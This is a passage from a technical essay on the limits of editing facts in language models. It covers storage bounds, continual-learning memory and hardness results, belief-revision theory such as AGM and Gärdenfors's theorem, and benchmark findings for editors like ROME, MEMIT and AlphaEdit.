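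This weakness comes from the storage rule, not from shared weights. The rule adds each new fact without accounting for what the matrix already returns for that key. Least squares does account for it, so it needs only linearly independent keys, not orthogonal ones. Seventy-five keys in 384 dimensions will normally be independent. If every pair of them had a cosine similarity of exactly 0.7, a perfect edit to one key would need an update with a norm of 1.8|δ|, less than twice the minimum for any edit to a key of length 1.

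In another experiment, Zahn and colleagues stored 100 facts and updated 10 of them. None of the updates worked, and the memory returned only 1.1% of the other facts correctly. The researchers attribute this loss to damage from the updates. But in the first experiment, accuracy had already fallen to 1.3% with 75 facts, so the memory had probably lost nearly all of the 100 before the updates began.

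The measured density may not apply to language models either. It comes from a model trained to place similar sentences together, whereas an editor works with the keys inside a feed-forward layer. *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?* reports relatively high orthogonality among such keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama-2-7B. Zahn and colleagues apply the constraint only to facts that a system writes while in use, and accept that ordinary training stores facts in weights.

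A follow-up study, *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), found no such collapse for facts in a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly with up to 7,000 facts in its context, and confused none of 1,000 facts chosen to have similarities above 0.95. Zahn and Chana had expected it to get worse as they added similar facts. The model keeps separate vectors for every token in a prompt, so storage grows with each fact, but at 8,000 facts the prompt no longer fitted in the context.

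When Zahn and Chana had the model compress 2,000 facts into a summary of about 3,000 characters, it could then answer only 40% of the questions. The summary had about 1.5 characters per fact, so heavy losses are unsurprising given the counting bound.

As a remedy, Zahn and colleagues propose a table addressed by subject and relation, such as ("France", "capital"). With 16,309 Wikipedia facts, lookup by the exact address was always correct. Accuracy was 45.7% when the system had to find the fact by comparing the question's vector with stored vectors, so the hard part is again recognising which fact a question is about.

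### Remembering earlier edits

Even if the final model has ample capacity, an editor that handles requests one at a time may not know which changes would disturb earlier edits. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, study this problem for continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks without returning to old data. An edit or a batch of edits can count as a task.

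For each task *t*, let SAT*ₜ* be the set of parameter settings θ that meet some pass mark on it. The learner carries forward its current parameters θ*ₜ* and any extra information *I*ₜ. It never forgets if, after every task,

$$\theta_t\in \mathrm{SAT}_1\cap \mathrm{SAT}_2\cap\dots\cap \mathrm{SAT}_t .$$

Two settings are equivalent if they pass exactly the same possible tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues say that a learner has perfect memory if θₜ and *I*ₜ together contain enough information to recover at least one setting from every group of equivalent settings that passes all the tasks so far. They prove that a learner that never forgets must have perfect memory, provided that for each group, some sequence of tasks can single it out.

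The proof considers the worst case. Suppose the learner has lost track of one parameter setting that satisfies every task so far. Later tasks might rule out every setting except that one and its equivalents. The learner would then be unable to find a solution, although one exists.

Perfect memory in this sense requires a description of the remaining solutions, not all the old data, and this description can be short when the solutions form a simple shape. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) shows this for linear regression. Each task's exact solutions form a flat set (a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent), and the intersection of flat sets is flat too. The learner can therefore store one solution and a list of directions in which it can move while still solving the earlier tasks. New tasks can only shorten this list, so storage never grows.

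Peng and colleagues assume that at least one setting solves all the tasks exactly. Least squares has a compact summary even without this assumption, because the running sums of *kk*ᵀ and *vk*ᵀ determine the matrix with the smallest total error. Sequential updates that match batch editing rely on this property too. For the 14,336-dimensional keys of Llama-3 8B, the *kk*ᵀ sum has about 103 million distinct entries per layer, whether it covers a hundred facts or 44 million. The summary gives the best compromise among all the facts, but it can't make every one correct.

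For more general kinds of learning, no compact summary may exist. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove that some problems need memory proportional to the number of tasks. Their learner sees *k* tasks once each, may draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, and must end with an error of at most ε on every task. For suitable classes of yes-or-no rules, it needs on the order of

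$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits},$$

where *b* is the number of bits per example and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples the class can label in every possible way. The result holds even if the learner's final answer may be any function at all.

In a simple version of the proof, Alice sees the early tasks, Bob sees the last one, and Charlie must label a test example using only a message from Bob. Alice doesn't know which of her tasks will matter, so if her message to Bob is short, it contains almost no information about the relevant one, and Bob must then send Charlie a very long message.

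This bound holds even though a single rule in the class fits all the tasks and takes only about *db* bits to write down. The learner needs the memory because it can't identify that rule until it has seen all the tasks. Chen and colleagues show that if the learner can go through the tasks repeatedly, a number of passes proportional to log(*k*/ε) reduces the memory needed to nearly that of a single task.

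People who edit language models can usually use both solutions, since they can keep a log of edits and go back to it. At SERAC's 3 kilobytes per edit, a log of a million edits would take 3 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. A log of everything else that the model should preserve would be much harder to compile.

### Is finding a harmless edit computationally hard?

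The other theorem by Knoblauch and colleagues states that continual learning without forgetting is NP-hard if the solution sets can include all polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as cubes, or all tropical hypersurfaces, which are the creases in certain piecewise-linear functions. A fast method for solving an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

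The proof reduces learning to a question about overlap. A learner that can always find a setting in the intersection of two solution sets can also be used to decide whether the sets overlap at all. (The formal definition requires success on every sequence of tasks, which is impossible if two sets don't overlap, so the theorem makes sense only for learners that succeed whenever a solution exists.)

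The polytope half of the theorem doesn't follow from the work it cites. Tiwary's *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* proves that listing all the corners or faces of an intersection can be NP-hard. Deciding whether two polytopes overlap is a different, easier problem, which a linear program solves in polynomial time if their faces or corners are given.

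This undermines the main example, in which a linear model must predict every data point to within ε. Each data point puts two linear constraints on θ, so a learner could store the constraints and solve one linear program. The problem therefore can't be NP-hard unless P = NP. Peng and colleagues repeat the polytope claim, though their own results don't depend on it.

The other half has better support, since Theobald's *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* proves hardness results for deciding whether tropical hypersurfaces intersect. But Knoblauch and colleagues give no example of a learning task whose solutions form such a surface.

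Finding the best weights for even a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard in general, so optimal training is hard even with a single task, where there is no earlier task to forget. This difficulty depends on the network being small for its data, because a two-layer network with at least as many hidden units as data points can fit them all exactly.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that finding a guaranteed repair for a trained network is NP-hard even if only one layer may change. A weight in a ReLU network helps determine both the output within each linear region and where the regions end. Changing a weight can therefore move an input into another region, where the output depends on that weight differently.

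Sotoudeh and Thakur make two copies of the network. One stays frozen and determines which units are active. The other computes the output, and the repair changes one of its layers. For any given input, the output is then a linear function of the changes to that layer, so linear programming can find the smallest weight change that makes the repair in polynomial time. Even a small weight change can still alter many answers, and the repaired system is no longer an ordinary network because it has to run both copies.

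Repair may be harder still when the requirements cover infinitely many inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most *k* parameters can make a network's output acceptable for every input in a region. This combines a search for a set of changes with a search for any input on which those changes fail. The paper proves that if the parameters can take only finitely many values, as they do in a computer, the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which probably contains problems harder than any in NP. It conjectures, but does not prove, that the problem is as hard as the hardest in this class.

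All these results concern the worst case. Training is also NP-hard, yet gradient descent routinely trains large networks, and existing editing methods find changes that produce the new answer. Hardness matters more when a method fails, because there may be no practical way to find out whether a better edit exists.

### How far away the limits are

Current methods fail long before storage runs out. MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after about 2,000 sequential edits. Even 10,000 edits with 17-bit answers contain only 170,000 bits, about 1/94,000 of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. The 150,000 ZsRE edits made with KLOD would take up about 1/6,000 of that capacity, and the thirteen edits in Guo's budget total only 221 bits.

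Most editors change only a few matrices, but even one has a large storage capacity. The matrix that ROME-style methods edit in a layer of Llama-3 8B has about 59 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 7 million answers.

A model may already be full to capacity before editing. If so, adding 10,000 entirely new facts would have to displace other information, but only about 170,000 bits. After BetaEdit made 10,000 edits, most of which replaced existing answers, the share of neighbouring prompts that the model answered correctly fell by more than half. The counting bound can't explain such a large loss of accuracy on those prompts.

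An editor that keeps every protected value in a layer of Llama-3 8B exactly unchanged reaches a proven limit much sooner, because it runs out of dimensions after at most 14,336 independent keys.

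## Facts that follow from the edited fact

Some of the prompts labelled "unrelated" in a locality test may be logically connected to the edited fact. If so, a model can't keep all its old answers and remain consistent after the edit. Adding storage doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't determine which answers the edit should change.

### An edit that forces a choice

Suppose that a model holds three things about a vote in parliament:

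- *p*: the Liberal Party supports the subsidy;
- *if p then q*: if the party supports the subsidy, Ms Smith votes for it;
- *q*: Ms Smith votes for it.

Suppose an operator changes *q* (Ms Smith supports the subsidy) to not-*q*. If the model keeps both *p* (her party supports the subsidy) and the conditional "if *p*, then *q*", they still imply *q*, which contradicts the edit. A consistent model must therefore drop at least one of them, so either the party opposes the subsidy or Ms Smith breaks with her party.

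If a benchmark lists both as unrelated, a consistent model can keep at most one of the two answers. If a protected set of *n* prompts contains *m* separate pairs like this one, a consistent model must change at least *m* answers, so its locality is at most 1 − *m*/*n*. This limit concerns answers rather than weights, so it applies to a gate or a lookup table as much as to ROME. A lookup table can still score 100% on both edit success and locality, but only by giving answers that contradict each other.

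The edit request specifies only that Ms Smith votes against the subsidy, which doesn't settle which of the other two beliefs the model should drop. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about the training objective. A request specifies the output for one piece of text, so infinitely many models satisfy it perfectly and differ on every other prompt. Minor engineering choices can affect which of these models an editor produces. On a Llama 3.1 model, MEMIT with one learning rate lowered from 0.5 to 0.01 did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, a variant designed to stop the new answer from spreading to other questions.

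### Stating what stays fixed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the missing information the "deduction anchor": the part of the old knowledge that stays true throughout the edit. Write *K* for the statements that the model holds true, *E* for the edit, *A* for the anchor, and *B*(*S*) for everything that follows logically from a set *S*. They assume that *K* is closed, meaning that it already contains everything that follows from it. The statements to delete, *D*, and the edited knowledge, *K′*, are then

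$$D=\{k\in K:\ \neg k\in B(A\cup E)\},\qquad K'=B\big((K\setminus D)\cup E\big).$$

The anchor and the edit together refute some old statements. The procedure deletes these, adds the edit and draws all the conclusions. In the vote example, anchoring *p* deletes the conditional, and anchoring the conditional deletes *p*. For the procedure to work, the remaining statements must not imply anything that the anchor and the edit refute:

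$$\text{for every } k\in B(K\setminus D),\quad \neg k\notin B(A\cup E).$$

Liu and colleagues prove three theorems about this condition.

If the condition fails, the result is **Knowledge Explosion**, in which *K′* contains every possible statement. This happens because some statement *k* follows from what remains, while its negation follows from the anchor and the edit. *K′* then contains both, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything.

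The **No-Anchor Fallacy** theorem covers edits that contradict something in *K* and are "non-local", meaning that *K* contains two statements that the edit refutes jointly but not separately. For such an edit, the empty anchor violates the condition, but some other anchor satisfies it. In the vote example, the empty anchor fails because not-*q* alone refutes neither *p* nor the conditional, so both stay and together imply *q*. One can find an anchor that works by going through *K* one statement at a time and keeping each one that is consistent with the edit and with those already kept. The order determines which statements stay. If *p* comes before the conditional, for example, *p* stays and the conditional is removed.

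**Max-Anchor Fallacy.** Anchoring every statement that the edit alone doesn't refute also violates the condition, because the anchor then includes both *p* and the conditional.

The first theorem needs the extra assumption that the anchor is consistent with the edit. The largest anchor is inconsistent with the edit, so together they imply every statement, including the negation of every old one. The formula therefore deletes all of *K*, which leaves only the edit and its consequences rather than an explosion. This error matters little because neither result would be useful in practice.

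The assumption that *K* is closed causes a bigger problem. If *K* contains *q*, it also contains "*q* or *r*" and "*q* or not-*r*" for any other statement *r*, such as "it is raining in Oslo". Not-*q* refutes neither statement alone, but it refutes the pair, because together they imply *q*. Every edit that contradicts *K* and leaves some other question open therefore counts as non-local, even if no other fact depends on the one it changes. To satisfy the condition, the anchor and the edit must refute one of the two statements, which settles whether *r* is true. Since *r* can be anything, an acceptable anchor has to settle every question, including questions that *K* leaves open, and nobody could write such an anchor down. The vote example doesn't have this weakness, because *p* and the conditional conflict with the edit without these artificial statements.

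Liu and colleagues propose a more modest, practical remedy, which is to replace the bare fact with a description of an event that implies what stays the same. A bare edit might make the musician Toko Yasuda a pianist. Their version has her working as a violinist until 2023 and taking up the piano in 2024, so answers about her earlier career shouldn't change. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write such descriptions for 15,157 CounterFact edits. For 500 of these, they added five questions each, including one that the description doesn't answer, such as how many hours a day she practised, where the correct reply is "I don't know".

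In tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, an automatic scorer rated how well answers to the other questions agreed with the event, on a scale from 0 to 1. After an edit for a single event, ROME and MEMIT scored 0.34, no better than the unedited model. Putting the description in the prompt scored 0.74. Liu and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes the model to recite the event before answering, scored 0.52. With 59 events, the score for prompting fell to 0.50, while their method stayed at 0.52.

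ROME and MEMIT scored poorly partly because they received each event as three to six separate facts, often about one subject, and both methods do badly when several edits share a subject's key. But even the fine-tuned model was poor at recognising the open questions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.31. A clearer request gives the editor more information about what should change, but doesn't ensure that it makes the change correctly.

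### Choosing which beliefs to give up

Philosophers and computer scientists studied this choice long before language models. The standard theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and goes by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM builds a revision from two simpler steps. To accept a new statement *a*, first remove enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply not-*a*, then add *a*:

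$$K*a=(K\div\neg a)+a .$$

In the removal step, AGM takes the largest subsets of *K* that don't imply the unwanted statement, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. In the vote example, some of these subsets contain *p* and others contain the conditional. If the two kinds seem equally good, the model drops both beliefs and has no opinion on either. AGM therefore allows a model to leave questions open by dropping beliefs that the edit doesn't refute.

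The theory doesn't determine which subsets are best. An operation satisfies AGM's six basic rules for removal exactly when it can be constructed this way, whatever the selection. One proposal is to rank beliefs by "entrenchment", or how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. Someone still has to supply the ranking, but a law of nature would usually outrank a single observation.

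A model's old answers don't determine the correct new ones either. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same statements follow from Abe's beliefs and from Bob's. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A benchmark that works out the correct new answers only from the old ones would predict the same answers for both men, so it must be wrong about one of them.

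### Gärdenfors's theorem

We could tell Abe from Bob by asking, "If the party doesn't support the subsidy, will Ms Smith vote for it?" Abe would say yes and Bob no. This suggests recording a model's answers to all such questions as part of its beliefs, so that the record determines how the model should revise those beliefs.

The idea rests on a principle called the Ramsey test: accept "if *a* then *b*" exactly when revising your beliefs by *a* would lead you to accept *b*. Gärdenfors proved in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986) that this test conflicts with three plausible rules for revision:

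- Success: after revision by *a*, the beliefs include *a*.
- Consistency: if the old beliefs are consistent and *a* is too, so are the new beliefs.
- Preservation: if *a* is consistent with the old beliefs, all of them stay.

Preservation is a logical version of locality. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, give a short proof in two steps.

The first step shows that if one set of beliefs contains another, it still does after both are revised in the same way. Suppose that *K* contains everything in *G*, and that revising *G* by *a* gives *b*. By the Ramsey test, *G* contains "if *a* then *b*". *K* therefore contains it too, so revising *K* by *a* also gives *b*.

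The second step uses three belief states. In *G*, someone has learned that it is raining in Uppsala; in *H*, that it is snowing in Lund; and in *K*, both. We then revise each state by "it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund". This is consistent with *G*, so by Preservation the revised *G* keeps the belief that it is raining. It is also consistent with *H*, so the revised *H* keeps the belief that it is snowing. By the first step, the revised *K* must contain both beliefs. But by Success it must also contain "not both", which violates Consistency.

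The proof needs little more than a system that can learn two independent facts, separately or together. Levi's *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test* describes the result as a dilemma for those who explain conditionals through belief revision.

### Replies to the theorem

Lindström and Rabinowicz discuss giving up Preservation. A district attorney who believes that a suspect is guilty may reasonably drop that belief after finding evidence that makes guilt less likely, even though the evidence is logically consistent with guilt. Preservation is more plausible if belief means certainty, because the standard Bayesian rule never lowers a probability of 1 after evidence that had some chance of appearing. Even so, someone certain that most swans are white might start to doubt it after seeing many black ones.

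They also propose a stricter Ramsey test, which accepts "if *a* then *b*" only if revising the current set of beliefs, or any larger set, by *a* gives a set that contains *b*. At least one of the two conditionals in the weather example then fails the test, because *K* is a larger set and revising it requires giving up the belief in rain or the belief in snow.

Levi responds by exempting conditionals from Preservation. He treats a conditional as a judgement about what to believe after a revision, not a belief about the world, so it doesn't belong in the set that Preservation protects. Someone in state *G* accepts "if not both, then it is raining in Uppsala", and someone in *H* accepts "if not both, then it is snowing in Lund". Anyone who learns both facts has to drop at least one of these conditionals, but loses no belief about the weather. Levi's approach has trouble with conditionals inside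 other conditionals, such as "if the watch will be damaged if I dive with it, I have been cheated". Leitgeb (2010), in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*, classifies the possible solutions and constructs formal models for conditionals that, as in Levi's view, don't describe the world.

The theorem shows that a locality test shouldn't require every answer to a "what if" question to stay the same after an edit, even when the new fact contradicts nothing. If a model answers these questions as the Ramsey test requires and keeps its ordinary facts, then adding snow to rain, or rain to snow, must change at least one of those answers. A benchmark that counted this change as damage would penalise correct reasoning. The theorem doesn't show that a model can't answer "what if" questions, or that adding a fact must damage others.

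The theorem also covers only some conditionals. "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" concerns what to believe on learning that Oswald was innocent. "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have" concerns how history would have gone. As Lindström and Rabinowicz point out, the Ramsey test fails for the second kind. Many of the "what if" questions people ask are of that kind.

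### Comparing edited models with exact answers

Most real facts make others more or less likely instead of strictly implying them. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes the right result of an edit even harder to define, and they list twelve open problems.

| Area | Problems |
|---|---|
| Defining the task | The right conclusions depend on the model's other beliefs; many possible worlds may fit an edit; some edits have consequences that nobody can work out; edits come without a source or context; working out every consequence takes computation |
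| Building benchmarks | People struggle to judge how likely one fact makes another; many test facts are vague; testing error correction requires facts that the particular model gets wrong |
| Treating models as having beliefs | A model may imitate many authors instead of having one set of beliefs; it may be more like a database, which has no aim of consistency; training may not have taught it to revise beliefs; it can express confidence in words or in probabilities, and an edit may change the wrong one |

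If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If it learns that a new species is a vertebrate, it should change its estimate of whether the species is venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much.

To get exact answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they controlled how facts depend on each other. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata entries and made some properties depend on others, such as a person's occupation on where they studied. They then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on the text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. For a subject *s* with an unknown place of study *u*, the Bayesian probability of an occupation *o* is

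$$P(o\mid s)=\sum_u P(o\mid u)\,P(u\mid s).$$

Suppose an edit raises the probability that someone attended a certain school of architecture to 95%. If 60% of its former students are architects, compared with 4% of everyone else, the probability that this person is an architect should be about 57%. The formula doesn't require the choice in the vote example because the designers had already decided which property depends on which.

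Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with a rank-one update, a method earlier work had found competitive with ROME. The table shows the cases where the edit should also change the most likely answer to a dependent question.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited prompt | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
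| Average error in the dependent fact's probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on the edited property of other subjects | 91% | 90% |

The edit worked and hardly affected other subjects, but almost all the model's answers to questions that depend on the edited fact were wrong. The model probably kept its old answers to these questions, although the correct answers had changed. If so, an ordinary locality test that included these questions would have counted this failure as a success.

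The model also often failed to label the edited sentence as true, even after it had learned to complete that sentence with the new answer. Hase and colleagues note that it hadn't learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean, so its answers were already incoherent before the edit. They tested only one small model and one editor, and suggest that a larger model might do better.

### Fact-checking and negation

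Some consequences follow from the edit alone, so a failure to draw them can't be justified by the choice of anchor. For example, if an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should judge the statement that her mother tongue is English to be true. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then asked it to judge whether such statements were true or false.

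| Editor and dataset | Edit success | Accuracy at judging the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Multi-CounterFact | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| MEMIT, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 82.4% | 47.3% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 96.5% | 48.8% |
| EMMET, MQuAKE | 38.2% | 74.1% |

With AlphaEdit on Multi-CounterFact, the model usually completed the sentence with the new answer, but it judged the same sentence true less than a third of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the old fact still influenced the model's judgement, although a general tendency to answer "false" could also contribute. The last row is an exception, with a higher score on judging than on completion. A few other combinations with low edit success also scored slightly higher on judging.

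Liu and colleagues also tested negated prompts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" after an edit that changed her mother language to English. Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer for 73.1% of these prompts on Multi-CounterFact and 87.5% on zsRE, but only 4.2% on Wiki-CounterFact. Language models may handle such prompts badly even without editing, so results for the unedited model would show how much of the failure comes from the edits.

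Reversing the edit gives stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make the model complete the "is not" sentence with "English", then prompted it with the "is" sentence. On Multi-CounterFact it gave "English" 83.0% of the time, even though this contradicts the edited statement. The edit's location helps explain this, because the key at "Darrieux" is the same for both prompts and the "not" can affect only later parts of the network.

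Liu and colleagues conclude that precise editing conflicts with learning the full meaning of a fact, because it rewards any shortcut that produces the target word. Their results are good evidence that such shortcuts are common, but don't prove that every precise edit must rely on one.

### Ripple effects in conversation

An edit can also change the correct answers to questions that combine the new fact with facts already in the model. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. For example, if Messi joins Inter Miami, he now plays in Major League Soccer. Editing methods usually do badly on tests where the model must complete a sentence with the derived answer straight away.

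Ye and colleagues got much better results by asking the questions in an ordinary chat. They edited Qwen3.5-9B with several methods and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact. On questions that needed more than one step, the unedited model scored 6.4. After editing, the score was 65.8 with ROME and 60.8 with MEMIT. With ROME, 56.7% of the answers scored 100 and 24.2% scored 0.

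Most of the correct answers came from step-by-step reasoning, in which the model wrote out the edited fact and then combined it with another fact it had learned. An edit therefore doesn't have to write every consequence into the weights if the model can derive some of them when prompted. Stronger models generally did better, but even in Qwen3.5-9B, ROME's new answer spilled over to other properties of the edited subject in 67% of sentence-completion tests.

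This kind of reasoning also works only from the edited fact to its consequences, so it doesn't remove old information that conflicts with the edit. A model edited to record that Ms Smith votes against the subsidy could correctly infer how her vote affects the result, yet still generate the claims that her party supports the subsidy and that she votes for whatever her party supports.
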